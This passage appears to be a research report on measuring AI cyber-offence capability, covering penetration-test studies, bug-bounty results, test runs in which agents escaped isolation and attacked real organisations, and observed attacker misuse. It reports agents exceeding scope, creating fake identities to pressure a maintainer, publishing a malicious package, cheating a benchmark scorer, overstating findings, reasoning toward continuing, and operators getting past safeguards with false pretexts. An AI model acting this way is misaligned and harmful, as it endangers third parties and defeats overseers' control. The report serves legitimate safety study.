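If *b* is 5% and *ℓ* is 50%, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding. Without bans, the same attacker would eventually succeed by continuing to try. The same is true of anyone running an open-weight model privately, even if the model often refuses. The 10% figure assumes that a banned attacker can't open another account, which is why identity checks matter.

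In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested what an unsophisticated attacker could do with GLM-5.3. Starting from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, the model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. No company that hosted the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work.

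The researchers were not beginners, though, and their work on Firefox cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a separate flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. The study is good evidence that GLM-5.3's safeguards were no obstacle and that its ability extends to current software, but weaker evidence that a novice could repeat the result.

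A developer can instead try to make the model itself worse at hacking before releasing it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. Yet Ament and colleagues thought early benchmark data showed it might be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like theirs. Someone could also train the ability back in. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how the company prepared for this by training its own open-weight model to solve capture-the-flag tasks, then comparing it with other models. Testing only the model as released would have missed any ability an attacker could add through further training.

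### Today's risk or next year's

Scores from tests run with safeguards off may exaggerate the present danger to the public, because a working exploit is only one part of an attack and the best closed models refuse much of the work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploits. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, extends the argument to open-weight models. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert saw little public evidence of change and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April.

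A month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and a series of serious vulnerability disclosures in October made Lambert less confident. Lambert still mostly stands by the original argument but doubts that "fine" describes a period of expensive and urgent repairs.

Safeguards-off scores can also be read as forecasts of what freely available models will soon allow. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, considers privately run models the greater danger because they could help criminals with many parts of their work at once. If the lag UK AISI measured still holds, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra's November 2026 result on Zero Energy between March and June 2027. June is more likely, since the lag was longer on cyber ranges than on narrow tasks. If the lag returned to ten months, the date would move to September. Developers could also decide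 not to release such a model.

The evidence better supports reading closed models' results as a forecast, as long as the date is treated as uncertain. The best open-weight model's results are a better guide to today's public risk than the closed model's unrestricted score or its public version's score. By that measure, a person with modest skills could already use GLM-5.3 for some multi-stage attacks, but in late 2026 there was no public evidence that any open-weight model could solve a network like Zero Energy.

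Open-weight models also help defenders, so their spread does not necessarily lead to more successful attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Papadatos calls that overstated, because a ransomware group can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

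## Authorised tests on live systems

Defenders can also run agents against their own systems in a penetration test, which is an attack that an organisation permits in order to find its weaknesses. Since 2025, several organisations have let agents carry out all or part of such a test on live systems or close copies. Unlike a range, a live system has forgotten machines, oddities that look like flaws but aren't, and detection software that someone relies on.

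A live system also has no complete list of flaws to check reports against. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) point out that a report matching no known flaw may be a false alarm or a discovery. They recommend that experts regularly review such reports and update the list of known flaws. Most of these researchers work for Ethiack, a company that does this kind of testing, but the problem is real. Testers therefore usually count valid findings, which are reported weaknesses that an expert or the system's owner has confirmed. Most valid findings fall far short of a complete intrusion.

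### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison with human testers. Ten professionals and several agents tested Stanford's computer science network, which has about 8,000 machines. Everyone started with a student's login. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work over four days and received $2,000 each. A researcher watched every agent run and could stop it, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network.

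Each valid finding was scored on its severity (*w*, from 1 to 8), how hard it was to detect (*d*) and how hard it was to exploit (*e*). A tester who exploited the weakness scored *d* + *e* + *w*, while one who only confirmed that it existed scored *d* − 0.2*e* + *w*. Testers therefore lost more points for leaving a weakness unexploited if it was harder to exploit.

| Tester | Reports | Valid | Score |
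|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS is the researchers' own scaffold. A supervising model gives tasks to other models, up to eight at once in this test, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The version with several models scored higher overall than nine of the ten professionals. It came second on severity and third on difficulty, so its high overall rank doesn't depend on how the researchers combined the two scores.

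There are two reasons for caution. Each agent's score comes from a single run, and the researchers acknowledge that the samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests. They also mention in an appendix that they designed a second version of the scaffold after studying how one of the professionals worked on this network. If that version is the one that placed second, some of its success came from tuning on the test.

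The network's size seems to have made flaws harder to find. Among 8,000 machines, ARTEMIS missed flaws that it could exploit once it knew where to look, whereas a few harmless programs had barely hindered the agents that Luo and colleagues tested. The ARTEMIS researchers chose four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. It found each flaw at least once.

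Some of the differences came from tools. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical flaw that they could reach through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS could barely use. But ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers refused to load its page.

No one appears to have published a repeat of this study with human testers and 2026 models, so the ranking covers agents more than a year old.

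### The cost of a valid finding

The professionals submitted 71 reports, of which 69 were valid. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which 15 were valid. In one false alarm, an agent reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the server had sent it back to the login page.

False alarms complicate the study's best-known cost claim, that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour while a professional costs $60. The $18 version used only GPT-5 and beat half of the professionals, but the version that came second cost $59 an hour.

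Over ten hours, those rates come to about $30 per valid finding for the cheaper version and $66 for the better one, before anyone checks the reports. If checking takes an hour per report at $60, which is an invented figure, both versions cost about $140 per valid finding, because the cheaper one raised more false alarms. On the same assumption, the professionals cost about $350 per valid finding, based on their pay in the study. The agents still cost less, though these figures leave out the wages of the researcher who watched them.

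An attacker would not pay for a supervisor or a careful report. A false lead would waste some of the attacker's time and might trigger an alert on the target's network.

### Two exercises in the UK government

UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of the institute's own research platform. The target was a staging copy, a separate version for trying out changes, which had no real data or users but had defences identical to the live platform's. The institute assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data or credentials.

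The staff tried three methods. They had a model review the source code, let an agent probe the running system by itself, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. Code review was the easiest to start and produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical". Many of these flaws were less serious than their labels suggested, or impossible to exploit. Sorting the reports took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that code review became the most labour-intensive method.

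The other two methods both uncovered a weakness in how the platform separated users. Exploiting it took five steps and gave an ordinary user access to other people's work. UK AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the whole attack using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens.

This is closer to a real intrusion than most of the ARTEMIS findings, because the agent moved between users' areas and reached data it wasn't supposed to see. Nobody had planted the route. However, the agent began inside the platform, so the exercise provides little evidence of how an outsider would have got in. The institute doesn't report how many runs failed or how long a human tester would have needed.

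The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a test that involved more organisations but was less like a live attack. Teams from nine government organisations spent a month using leading models to search public government code for weaknesses. They reported 407 findings at a token cost of £13,000, or about £32 each. The cost excludes staff time, and the findings include weaknesses that other protections already covered. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

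The teams did not attack running networks, so some of the flaws they found could have been useless to an attacker, as flaws in any software can be. But a criminal could search the same public code without permission.

The Coordination Centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how teams used it, since many leading and nearly leading models performed similarly at scanning code. One team had a series of agents challenge each finding, and one agent downgraded a supposed flaw after confirming that a backup mechanism was in place. In UK AISI's tests, every model found something worth fixing, but only the most capable ones combined several flaws into an attack. A cheaper model may therefore be adequate for finding individual weaknesses but not for combining them.

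### XBOW and the HackerOne ranking

HackerOne runs programmes in which organisations invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems, often for a reward called a bug bounty. In June 2025, the security company XBOW announced that its agent, also called XBOW, had reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) then reported that the agent ranked first worldwide for the second quarter. Waisman is XBOW's head of security, and the company sells the agent.

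Bug-bounty reports are useful evidence because the organisations that receive them have no reason to flatter the agent. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of its nearly 1,060 submissions. At the time, 886 had reached one:

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 15% |
| Accepted but not resolved | 303 | 34% |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 | 23% |
| Informative only | 209 | 24% |
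| Not applicable | 36 | 4% |

These figures don't fit the company's statement that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable problem. The owners had accepted 49% of the submissions. Including duplicates, which presumably described real flaws that someone else had reported first, raises the share to 72%. XBOW notes that many of the "informative" reports described types of flaw that a programme's rules excluded, so some of those may have been real too.

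XBOW calls the agent fully autonomous, but people helped choose its targets and reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires. The agent's findings also went through separate automatic checks. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who led the research, warns against trusting a language model when it reports a flaw. The acceptance rate therefore reflects the human help and automatic checks as well as the underlying model, which would have done worse alone.

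First place also doesn't mean XBOW was the most skilled hacker. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins says such tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. Most of XBOW's recent findings were of medium severity, though owners rated a third high or critical. People also objected to ranking a funded company against individuals, and HackerOne now ranks the two separately.

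The number of flaws an agent finds still matters for estimating risk, because a criminal who isn't after a particular victim could use many ordinary ones. XBOW's founder told CyberScoop that the agent cost more to run than it earned in bounties, so cost was still an obstacle in 2025. A criminal could have earned more or less than the bounties from the same flaws.

### How permission changes the test

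On the university network, the IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that the defences would normally have blocked. Neither the agents' scores nor the professionals' therefore measure how far an intruder would get before someone stepped in. The approvals don't obviously favour agents over professionals, since both worked on the same network.

The staging copy of UK AISI's platform had working detection systems. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use credentials. An organisation with only the basic system might have missed a similar intruder. UK AISI doesn't say when the first alert came or whether its staff could have responded in time.

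The security company Sophos ran a test without trying to hide the activity, and its monitoring systems raised many more alerts. In *We let OpenClaw loose on an internal network. Here's what it found*, McKerchar describes running OpenClaw, an AI agent, on one of the company's older networks, which was in real use. The agent made 23 useful findings and cut one stage of reconnaissance from three days to three hours. McKerchar thinks a stealthy test would have needed a different design, and that the models, which already refused regularly, would have refused more often.

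The time saving applies to one stage and excludes preparation. The team spent most of its time building rules and procedures to stop the agent from damaging the network, and a person had to approve some of its actions. An attacker could skip much of that work.

The rules of an authorised test can also make an agent look less dangerous than it is. The ARTEMIS study banned phishing and anything likely to cause an outage or lock people out of their accounts. Sophos kept its agent away from most of the company's critical systems. XBOW lost access to one HackerOne programme because the programme banned automatic scanners. A criminal could ignore all these limits, but would face defenders who had not agreed to let the attack continue. The published tests don't show which difference matters more.

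The organisations that publish are not a random sample either, because a company whose agent found nothing has less reason to write about it. Sophos picked a network that its own testers had not examined for a while, so that the agent would have a decent chance of finding something. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, from August 2026, presents praise from selected customers alongside benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues did report failures, including three agents that found nothing, but those three competed with the team's own scaffold.

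### Benchmark scores next to live results

If benchmark scores predict success on live systems, an agent that does better on one should usually do better on the other. The ARTEMIS study allows a small check, because three of its agents also have scores on Cybench:

| Agent | Cybench | University network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 points |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 points |
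| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 points |

The two GPT-5 percentages correspond to 18 and 17 solves out of 37 tasks, so changing the scaffold made a difference of one task. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 2.7 times as many points as CyAgent with the same model. ARTEMIS had only six valid findings to CyAgent's four, but two of the six were critical, while CyAgent's were all of medium severity.

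Persistence probably explains much of the gap. An agent testing a network, unlike one solving a puzzle, has to decide whether there is anything left to find. CyAgent stopped in under two hours, while ARTEMIS summarised its progress and started again whenever it would otherwise have stopped.

Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, concludes that benchmarks greatly understate what agents can do in the real world. Jones works for Gray Swan, which sells AI security testing. The result does support the narrower claim that a puzzle set may not show which scaffold is better. Jones also calls the network hardened, which is hard to accept because all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw in it.

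By contrast, Incalmo, another agent in the same study, did far better in simulation than on the university network. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies in which Incalmo, a research system, reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the next best system managed three. On the university network, Incalmo with GPT-5 stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing, which Lin and colleagues blame on its rigid sequence of tasks. The tasks differed, and the simulated tests may have used other models, but Incalmo's lab score was clearly a poor guide to its performance on this network.

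Irregular tested GPT-5 before its release and judged that it was not yet a dependable offensive tool. XBOW (2025), which was promoting its own platform, reported that its agent became far more effective on live targets with GPT-5. XBOW did not dispute the official test results and credited the improvement to the combination of the model and the platform. Both accounts could be true, since a model can be unreliable alone and still improve a system that checks its work.

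Evidence for newer models is weaker still. XBOW (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 missed 75% fewer flaws than GPT-5, but it tested them on vulnerable copies of real applications, not live targets. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have perfect records on Zero Energy, but neither has a comparable public result from a live network. Such a result would do more than another range score to show how well range scores predict real intrusions. UK AISI may already have some of this evidence, because it ran several leading models against its cloud platform and regularly tests leading models on its ranges. It has not named the model that found the five-step attack.

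## Test runs that reached real organisations

Several models have accidentally attacked live systems outside authorised tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI all disclosed test runs in which agents acted against real organisations or people that nobody had meant to target. These cases show that some abilities measured in tests also work on real systems, but not how often they work, because accidents are not a representative sample of targets or attempts.

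### How the agents came to be online

The agents got access to the internet in three different ways:

| Disclosed by | Internet access | What agents did outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Granted on purpose | Targeted real people and an open-source project |
| Anthropic | Connected by mistake | Got into real systems in four incidents |
| Meta | Connected by mistake | Exploited a flaw in an outside service |
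| Google | Connected by mistake | Got into three companies' systems |
| OpenAI | Gained by the models | Compromised parts of Hugging Face |

UK AISI ran a challenge 122 times using seven models, with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Its investigation has found no real-world harm.

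The accidental connections all happened in tests built by Irregular, whose benchmarks supplied several results in earlier sections. CyberScoop reports that the company admitted it had "unintentionally" made the internet available. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September, which together involved seven runs. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed one case on 6 August. Google confirmed three in September, all of which happened in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Axios the same security problems caused the Google case and those at other developers. The three companies' disclosures are therefore not independent evidence that agents tend to end up on the open internet.

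OpenAI's models got online by themselves while attempting ExploitGym, the large benchmark of known flaws. Their environment was supposed to isolate them, so escaping it was already a successful attack on a live system.

Mythos 5 acted against real targets both when testers had told it that it had no internet access and when they had deliberately given it access, so neither set-up alone can explain its behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also contrasts the two set-ups.

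### Which abilities carried over

The Hugging Face incident is the strongest evidence that difficult skills carry over from tests to real systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging system. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated part of it. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the whole attack used at least three previously unknown flaws. Unlike in ExploitGym's tasks, the agents had no source code or description of a flaw to work from. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the abilities UK AISI had measured on its cyber ranges "do apply in real-world settings".

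One day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI argued that the models' ability to do this should not have surprised anyone. Models had already taken over a simulated company network, found zero-days and combined several flaws in one attack. Epoch AI had the benefit of hindsight and accepts that the details would have been hard to predict, but the test results it relies on came before the disclosure and did suggest that models could do something like this.

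Most of those results describe agents working alone, whereas the agents in this incident shared discoveries and divided the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents over seven days. OpenAI thinks pooling their work made them far more capable than any single agent. A benchmark that scores each agent separately would miss that gain, as well as the losses from agents that got in one another's way or refused to take part.

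Hugging Face is the only compromised organisation that the disclosures describe as catching the intruders itself. Its security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the attack, but only after the intruders had gained extensive access, most of it within about a day of first running code on the company's servers. OpenAI monitored its own test less successfully. A security alert led it to investigate on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, although one OpenAI team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May.

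Most of the other intrusions took much less skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and services that required no login. Google's model guessed a password in one case and used exposed credentials in the other two. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, also found that models had used basic methods in most of the summer's cases. These intrusions provide little evidence that a high score for writing exploits carries over to real targets, because the agents didn't need to write any. They do confirm that real targets can have easier ways in than the tests provide.

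A model can do poorly on a cyber range and still break into a real organisation. Anthropic's fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The released version completed an average of only about half the steps of The Last Ones, a cyber range. The open-weight Kimi K3 did about as well, so anyone can probably now download a model capable of similar break-ins.

The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Two victims are too few to support an estimate, but for these two, a cyber range without an active defender would have been realistic.

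### Why the cases give no success rate

Rates calculated from these disclosures do not measure an agent's chance of breaking into a real organisation. Anthropic found its first three incidents, covering six runs, by searching 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. That is about one run in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at UK AISI. But most of Anthropic's runs presumably never reached the internet, while UK AISI deliberately connected all of its runs, and its figure includes failed attempts.

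Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, so the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many targets agents tried and failed to enter. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's internal research model, which scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The other targets can't all be counted as failed break-ins, because scanning a target is not the same as trying to enter it. The case shows how an agent that can't reach its assigned target may look for an easier one.

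Victim counts can also overstate the number of intrusions. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed before the registry removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. One system still leaked credentials, which the model used to get into the company's live database. This was the only known intrusion that resulted from the package.

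UK AISI reports how many runs each model had, which allows a rough comparison. Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent. They were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so a single run may have contributed to out-of-scope actions in others.

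The tasks were also unusual, and agents often turned to real organisations because they were stuck. In some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although agents in some other runs went out of scope even with the instructions they needed. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks (of 898) that none of the company's models had ever solved. A criminal would choose targets for other reasons, such as money, and might direct the agent at them from the start.

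According to OpenAI, many agents had already obtained the correct ExploitGym flag by cheating, but kept going because they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. The published version of ExploitGym makes this check, but OpenAI's did not. If OpenAI also scored GPT-6 Astra without this check, the model's 42.4% is not comparable with the results of Wang and colleagues.

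UK AISI's agents caused no serious harm, but this is only weak evidence that they couldn't have. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. The same attempts might have succeeded with less careful people. The institute says that several cases came close to serious harm, and that human vigilance prevented it rather than a reliable technical barrier.

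Independent scrutiny is still limited. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the OpenAI incident, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own research systems.

### Whether the models took their surroundings for real

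The agents may have attacked real systems only because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. If so, the cases would be good evidence of ability but poor evidence of what an agent does when it recognises a target as real. Anthropic favoured this explanation in its first account. Claude's prompts had stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and Claude often described real systems as simulated.

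Six weeks later, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of that account. It had shown each piece of output from the incident, without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. In the original run, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

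The company then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. When told explicitly that the target was live, it never published the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

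Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic's research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Sabin reports that Google's model did the same, and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that it reportedly retrieved no information. Stopping once doesn't show that a model will stop reliably, though. When Anthropic replayed its research model's run, the model usually continued the attack.

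Confusion explains less of what happened at Hugging Face, where some agents wrote that they were attacking an outside company, probably without authorisation, and carried on. UK AISI calls its evidence mixed. It can't be certain when its agents understood that their actions were real, or say how likely such behaviour would be in other conditions.

Anthropic's experiments also have limits. The replays start partway through a run that has already gone wrong, a second model invents some of the responses, and AI graders classify most of the results. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models always correctly described their surroundings as simulated before acting. They might behave differently on a network they believed was real, and a contained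 test can't show whether they would unless it convinces them that its network is real.

This uncertainty matters more for predicting accidents than for predicting deliberate attacks. A criminal would tell the agent to attack, so the main questions are whether it would refuse and whether it could succeed. Several of these models attacked real companies after testers told them everything was simulated, which suggests that their judgement is an unreliable safeguard against users who lie to them.

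### Realism and containment

UK AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because agents needed to download tools. Removing access makes a test safer, but if an agent then fails, testers can't tell whether it lacked the skill or just a tool that it would normally have downloaded. The restriction therefore mainly weakens claims that a model *cannot* carry out an attack. It matters less when an agent succeeds without a connection, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy.

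Open internet access can also distort a score by letting agents look for the answers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A connection that lets agents fetch ordinary tools but not contact people or outside systems could be safer and more informative. UK AISI is adding such controls to its ranges and says it already had them in all its other evaluations. These controls still need careful testing, because OpenAI had also allowed only a narrow connection and its models got online anyway.

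Anthropic points out that good test ranges resemble real networks, so a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence to a model that it has left the exercise. Test builders can easily avoid some of this confusion by giving fictional companies names that no real company uses. In both the Opus 4.7 incident and Google's tests, the fictional company shared its name with a real one.

Testers can also tell the agent which systems it may attack. In July, Anthropic thought clear instructions about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its later replays suggest they are less effective than it thought. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier. The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction at the start could easily lose its effect.

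Leaving safeguards on would also make tests safer, but the tests would then measure only the released product. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's standard software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's misuse filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both companies tested their own protections after the fact, when they already knew what to look for.

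Live monitoring requires less of a compromise because it can leave an agent's abilities intact and intervene only when the agent goes out of scope. OpenAI did not monitor the models' written reasoning during these tests, but it estimates that its current system for doing so would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning can fail when that reasoning is wrong. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's argument that the environment was simulated. The company's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

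## What attackers have been seen to do with AI

Criminals and spies ask models to attack real targets, which nobody had done in the test runs that reached real organisations. By late 2026, there was enough public evidence about these criminal and spying attacks to compare them with test results. Attackers have used AI at every stage of an intrusion, but most recorded attacks relied on cheap or mid-range models and on weaknesses that defenders have known about for years.

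### Who sees an attack

AI developers have the most direct evidence of how attackers use AI, because they can read what a user asks a hosted model to do and what the model does. They can't see what that user does with a competitor's model or with an open-weight model on a private machine, and they may never learn whether the attack worked. They also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases are the most notable ones the company found, not typical misuse. Google DeepMind's catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts has similar gaps.

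The traces an attack leaves on a victim's network rarely prove that the attacker used AI. An AI agent often runs the same tools as a person, so investigators have to infer its use from signs such as inhuman speed. Many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and others never notice the attack.

Government agencies can combine victims' reports with secret intelligence. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of trends to 2028, uses classified material as well as industry, academic and public sources. NCSC therefore has a broader view than any one company, but outsiders can't check the classified material.

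These blind spots also make trends hard to read. The number of attacks that observers record as AI-assisted is

*R* = *T* × *u* × *r*

where *T* is the number of attacks they learn about, *u* is the share that used AI, and *r* is the share of those in which someone recognised it. Suppose observers learn of 1,000 attacks, half of which used AI, and recognise it one time in ten. They will record 50. If they get better at spotting agents and recognise one in five, they will record 100, although attackers have changed nothing.

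### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

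The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It explored networks, found and exploited flaws, tried stolen credentials on other machines and sorted the data it collected. People chose the targets and decided when to begin exploiting a flaw, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take.

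In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Even if every hour of Claude's work needed ten minutes of review, one operator could supervise about six attacks at once. This would mainly increase *A*, the number of attempts per attacker in the formula for yearly losses.

The estimate of 80 to 90% is less precise than it looks. Anthropic inferred it from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. An agent that divides its work into thousands of small requests will account for most of the activity by these measures, even if humans make the few decisions about whom to attack and what to steal.

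If "a handful" means three to six, the group got into 10 to 20% of its targets. This isn't comparable to a success rate on a cyber range, because skilled people chose the targets and could drop the unpromising ones. Anthropic also banned the accounts during its ten-day investigation and may have missed some intrusions.

Claude also slowed the operators down by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A test that only checks whether the agent found the flag wouldn't measure this problem, because a false claim during the run doesn't affect the score if the agent eventually succeeds.

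Several outsiders doubted the report. According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised it for describing off-the-shelf techniques and giving no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also criticises the lack of indicators. The Stack quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blaming "people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies.

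The missing indicators are a weakness because nobody outside could use the report to confirm the number of victims or search for others. That the techniques were ordinary is a weaker objection, since Anthropic itself said the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and its main claim was about how little human labour the attacks needed. LeCun's remark is about motives, and he worked for a competitor, so it has little bearing on whether the attacks happened as described.

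### What banned users asked for

A single campaign by a well-resourced state group isn't a guide to ordinary misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They counted how many used a model for each kind of task:

| Task | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or weakening defences, by any method | 84.4% |
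| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Moving between machines in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used AI to prepare for an attack or to avoid defences. Tests have mostly focused on exploiting flaws and, more recently, on crossing a network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used a model to cross a network. If attackers want AI mainly for avoiding defences, the shortage of tests with active defenders is even more serious than it seemed.

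The figures probably understate how often attackers use AI late in an attack. Anthropic bans accounts when it detects misuse, so some attackers may have lost access before reaching that stage. Others may do their most incriminating work with open-weight models, which no developer monitors. The researchers picked accounts with enough detail to classify. They recorded what people used the model for, but not whether those uses succeeded.

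Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm was possible. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. With several hundred accounts, a change that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. The score measures how worrying a case looks and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

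GTG-1002 received the maximum score, although it used a similar number of techniques to many medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues think it scored higher because its scaffold let Claude link the stages of an attack. This agrees with the ARTEMIS study, where a better scaffold greatly raised GPT-5's score on a real network.

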